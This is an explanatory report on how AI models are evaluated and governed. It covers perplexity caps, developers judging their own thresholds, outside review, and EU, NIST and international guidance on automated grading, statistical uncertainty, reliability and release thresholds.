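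Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the leading edge (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, and a real cap would push more effort into the later stages of training, so the slowdown could well be smaller. Halving the speed would still be a large effect, and a cap might be worth having as one measure among several.

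Comparing developers is harder still. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one developer's software splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,200. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so the second model appears to be past Pachocki's window although it is no better. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this part of the problem.

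The test text is a bigger obstacle to a fair comparison, since each company measures loss on its own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a developer could choose a test that makes its models look further from the limit. A shared text would solve this only if it stayed out of every developer's training data, so an outside body would probably have to hold it and run the test.

Loss is therefore better suited to tracking one developer's progress than to setting a common limit. Even within a company, someone has to decide which loss is too low, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Setting the number would require the same kind of judgement that people now use to interpret expert probing and uplift trials.

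### Developers judging themselves

In all three frameworks, the company that would lose money from a delay decides whether one is needed. Nine days before going public, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research. The day before the offering, a statement led by the Center for AI Safety criticised the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that the statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, and that the offering raised over $81 billion.

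Critics of OpenAI's framework have focused on how little it binds the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that it generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays proposes outside checks. Altman and Brockman in effect reply by pointing to the company's conduct. They say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki similarly says that publishing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Both steps put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but they don't let an outsider check a particular decision.

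Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps the company has taken voluntarily. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, receive every risk report. A report needs their approval if the case for going ahead rests heavily on other developers' models being just as risky.

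METR's assessment shows the value and limits of voluntary access. Anthropic let METR see internal test results, training data on its models' progress and staff interviews, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions, including one the company might not have welcomed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR about what that evidence showed. The review of the August risk report came out almost four months after the date of the models it covered, too late to affect their release.

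Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for AI research and a risk report omits so much that readers can't properly assess it. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and must approve the reviewers. But reviewers can only publish disagreements and recommendations, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

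## What evaluation frameworks advise

Outside evaluators now have official guidance on how to test a model, though most of it covers how to produce a score, not what score is good enough. The clearest example is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

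The document is for independent evaluators who run existing tests with automated grading. It does not cover how to interpret the results, so the retailer could follow every step and still not know whether 73.4% good replies is enough. The Network also leaves out expert assessments and uplift trials, though it suggests combining automated tests with other methods.

### Binding rules and voluntary advice

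Only the EU's rules have legal force. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter was finalised on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

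According to the Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity generally means that a result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. The SWE-bench tests that accepted only a function called "get_annotation" had such a flaw. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. METR found a failure of this kind when maintainers rejected about half of the code patches that had passed the tests. A result is reproducible if someone else can repeat the evaluation and get much the same answer. These duties normally fall on the model's developer, not on a retailer that builds a support assistant with it.

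NIST's guidance is all voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and testing belongs mainly to "measure". NIST has added several more detailed documents in 2026:

- AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, came out as a draft on 30 January, with comments open until 31 March.
- AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark scores, followed on 19 February.
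- AI 200-2, a draft method for designing evaluations, appeared on 7 August, with comments open until 6 October.
- SP 2400-801, a draft on uplift trials, appeared on 24 November.

The announcement of the newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" where earlier documents used "AI". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump wants to use instead of "artificial intelligence", as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

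The advice in AI 800-2 may still change. The Network was still citing the January draft in July, and its own document builds on that draft. NIST's AI centre also hosted Network members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) reports that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's own efforts. So when the Network and NIST recommend the same practice, their agreement is not independent evidence that the practice works.

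Voluntary advice can become more binding when other people rely on it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address certification, because evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. A buyer could also write one of NIST's practices into a contract, just as Utah wrote Nolla Health's safety protocol into one.

### When to automate the grading

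The Network advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading when they design an evaluation. Otherwise they may end up measuring qualities that a machine can easily score. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether its assistant resolves complaints. A program can check for an apology and an arrival date, so the team tests for those. Both are reasonable things to check, but they don't show whether the complaint was resolved. Someone would be more likely to notice this if the team had to justify automating the grading.

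The Network suggests using LLM judges with detailed rubrics for answers that a program can't verify. It also advises choosing between an LLM judge, whose verdicts can vary from run to run, and a rule-based program based on how complex the outputs are. In general, it sees automated evaluation as a baseline or screening tool that people should supplement with periodic review.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces the AI 800-2 draft, says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. That advice is realistic, but a tight budget doesn't make a score more valid, and an organisation without expertise is less likely to notice a bad one. NIST evidently didn't consider the matter settled, since it asked for comments on when automated benchmarks are more or less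 useful than other methods.

The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups signed, recommends that, for high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and healthcare, evaluators supplement automated benchmarks with human review, red teaming and field testing. NIST (2025) had already combined red teaming and field testing in its ARIA pilot.

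The Alliance had itself followed the draft guidance when it evaluated whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas by race. It used automated scoring, but people who audited the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed. For example, a faulty template might leave the buyer's details out of every question, and an automated judge that saw only the answers could still score them. The letter shows that human audits can find such failures, but not how much auditing is enough, because it doesn't report how many failures there were.

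Automation is still useful for detecting discrimination. A program can send a model thousands of pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's race and count how often the recommendations change. But it can't decide which differences matter, and the signatories consider this initial choice of what to measure the most consequential part of an evaluation. They want lawyers and compliance staff, as well as engineers, to help make that choice.

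### Checking automated scores against people

The Network, which gives the clearest advice, says evaluators who use automated scoring should validate it against human judgements on a representative sample. It calls this one of the most important ways the procedure differs from human grading. It recommends the same check for language models that search transcripts for cheating or other unwanted behaviour. Evaluators may also use several judges or rubrics, measure agreement between raters, and apply prediction-powered inference.

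The Network doesn't specify a sample size, a measure of agreement or a minimum result, so the retailer's comparison on 200 replies already meets the recommendation. The retailer could report only "validated against human judgements, with 85% agreement" and still follow the advice, without revealing that its judge misses nearly half of the bad replies. The Network could fix much of this by also recommending that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity and bias, each with a confidence interval.

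The Network says that evaluators should use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model to make a fair comparison. This prevents differences between graders from affecting the result. But Fiedler found that a single grader can still be more accurate on some models than on others, so evaluators may also need human ratings of each model's answers.

Under the Network's definition, a rubric is developed with subject experts. For more detail, the Network refers evaluators to a 2024 UK AI Security Institute post on long-form tasks, a method for evaluating scientific assistants. Evaluators may need to revise a rubric after seeing early outputs, and should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

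NFHA warns that the company that provides a judge model may withdraw it, a problem that agreement tests don't cover. Withdrawal stops the evaluation or forces a change of judge halfway through a series of tests. The signatories want evaluators to have a written plan for replacing the judge. The plan should include keeping the human-rated items to test the new judge.

### Reporting uncertainty

The Network asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent of confidence intervals). It also recommends calculating in advance how many items a test needs and running each item several times. How evaluators combine the repeated attempts affects what they measure. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, its average score is 60%. Given three attempts at a question, it gets at least two right 65% of the time and at least one right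 94% of the time. Any of these measures could suit some purpose, so evaluators have to state which one they use.

Evaluators should also avoid adjusting prompts and settings on the items they use for the final result. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, using 70–80% for adjustments (the tuning set) and keeping 20–30% for the reported score. With 200 items, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the reported score. A score of 74% on 50 items has a standard error of 6.2 points, twice as large as on all 200. The Network says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than the percentages. An evaluator with 200 expensive human-rated items might reasonably make adjustments on 50 and keep 150 for the final result.

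A standard error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included.

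Suppose an assistant answers *n* questions *K* times each and has a probability *pᵢ* of getting question *i* right. If the attempts are independent, the two squared standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*nK*);
- generalised accuracy: Var(*pᵢ*)/*n* + mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*nK*).

The extra term is there because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. Say the retailer tests its assistant on 100 questions. The assistant always gets 70 right, always gets 10 wrong and gets the other 20 right half the time, so its accuracy is 80%. The mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is 0.05 and the variance of *pᵢ* is 0.11.

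| Test | Standard error for these questions | Standard error for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one attempt each | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 questions, five attempts each | 1.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 questions, one attempt each | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |

Asking each question five times more than halves the error for the fixed set but barely reduces it for similar questions. Future customers won't send the same 100 questions, so the retailer needs to estimate generalised accuracy and should spend its budget on new questions. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation divided by √*n*, gives 4.0 points for the first test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this formula is valid for generalised accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about a fixed benchmark. It also notes that two models can differ significantly on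 a benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. Someone who then picks the higher-scoring model may be choosing the one that happened to suit those questions.

Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tested this method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, and the intervals for generalised accuracy were often narrower. The method requires more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them.

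On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the levels that the question writers had assigned. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers' labels may be poor even for people. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a model that can answer the questions labelled hard will also correctly answer those labelled easier.

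Both formulas treat every score as correct, so an evaluation with an LLM judge may also need prediction-powered inference to correct for the judge's errors.

### Reliability beside accuracy

Researchers at Princeton University argue that the AI 800-2 draft concentrates too much on accuracy. They point out that NIST's own risk framework makes "valid and reliable" the foundation of trustworthy AI. The framework defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. They want the final version to treat it as an objective in its own right, with four parts:

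- consistency, or whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness to new wording, changed data formats and technical faults;
- predictability, meaning whether the system can tell which tasks it is likely to fail;
- safety, which depends on how severe the failures are.

Their main evidence is that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but could fail when someone reworded a request. The researchers used only a few benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. The models are at least a year old, so current ones may be more reliable, but a buyer can't assume this from higher accuracy scores.

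AI 800-3 provides a way to measure consistency by dividing the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models were more consistent on each table question but varied more from one table question to another, a difference that the average scores don't show.

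Measuring predictability is harder because it requires very accurate grading. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in each of its answers and is right 95% of the time, but one in ten entries in the answer key is wrong. Its measured accuracy drops to about 86%, and it looks overconfident even though its confidence was exactly right. The Princeton researchers found this problem in a customer-service benchmark. When they removed tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

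The obvious objection to their proposal is its cost. They ran each task five times, so also testing four wordings of each request would take 20 runs per task. Much of this work needs no human raters, so a company that plans to let an agent issue refunds can probably afford it. A small evaluator comparing models for a low-risk use may do better to spend the money on a larger set of questions. The Network considers it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

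### Who sets the threshold

The Network leaves out interpretation, so the evaluator or its client chooses the threshold. It does require them to decide beforehand why they are doing the evaluation, and that purpose affects what they should measure. In its example of software that screens job applications, a company afraid of missing strong candidates should favour recall, the share of strong candidates that the software passes. A company that wants to filter out weak candidates should favour precision, the share of passed candidates who are strong.

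Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong. A lenient filter passes 30 people, 18 of them strong, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%. A strict filter passes 12 people, 11 of them strong, for a recall of 55% and a precision of 92%. Requiring at least 80% recall would accept only the lenient filter, while requiring at least 80% precision would accept only the strict one. For more on such business objectives, the Network refers evaluators to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation.

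The Network also encourages preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments and draft the report before testing the model. The draft is a good place to write down what score would lead to release, though the Network doesn't mention release thresholds when it discusses preregistration. Human baselines also help evaluators interpret scores, since 10% may be strong on a test that most experts fail and poor on one that most people pass.

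NIST's risk framework likewise leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announces the AI 200-2 draft, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation with a vague objective will therefore need to clarify it before the method can help.

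The critics want NIST to connect evaluation more closely to decisions. The Princeton University researchers point to aviation, where aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure. They suggest that similar thresholds should inform the deployment of AI, but don't propose values. Strict thresholds would be hard to test directly. By the rule of three, supporting a rate below one severe failure in 100,000 tasks takes 300,000 runs without a severe failure. Aircraft engineers can also draw on long experience with similar parts, which AI developers mostly lack.

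NFHA asks NIST to recommend what an organisation should do if an evaluation finds a system harmful or unfit for its purpose. This would be an improvement, because a threshold has little effect if nobody has decided what happens when a system misses it. The signatories also want explicit tests for discrimination and results for each protected group, which could reveal problems like the retailer's poor replies in Spanish. These requests may meet resistance, because slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March list an instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, though testing for unlawful discrimination is not the same thing.

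| Document | Requires | Recommends | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 (July 2025) | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, for developers that sign | | What result is good enough, which validity alone can't settle |
| International Network (July 2026) | Nothing | An explicit decision to automate, a check against human judgements, and intervals | Sample size, minimum agreement and interpretation |
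| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Nothing | Clear objectives, suitable benchmarks, statistical analysis and qualified claims | When other methods are better, on which NIST sought comments |
| NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026) | Nothing | Stating which kind of accuracy a score estimates, with a matching interval | Which kind suits the evaluator's purpose |
| NIST risk framework (January 2023) | Nothing | Testing that a system is valid and reliable | How much risk to tolerate |
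| Singapore starter kit (2026) | Nothing | Testing that suits the objectives of the business | Which errors matter most to that business |
| UK AI Security Institute post (2024) | Nothing | A method for evaluating scientific assistants on long tasks | Which score is good enough for a particular use |

None of this advice would have given the retailer its floor of 0.70, because that floor depends on the retailer's own costs. If a standards body set one pass mark for all support assistants, it would be wrong for most of them, since even this retailer's floor drops to a third if staff read every draft.

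The documents are more useful for deciding whether a system has reached a threshold that someone has already chosen. AI 800-3 would help the retailer decide how many questions to ask, and following the Network's advice would keep it from relying on the judge's uncorrected 82%. AI developers' own safety frameworks go further by attaching consequences to thresholds, but the company chooses both. Public bodies could ask for a similar commitment without choosing the threshold themselves. Before testing, an organisation would record its threshold, the costs behind it and what it will do if the system falls short.
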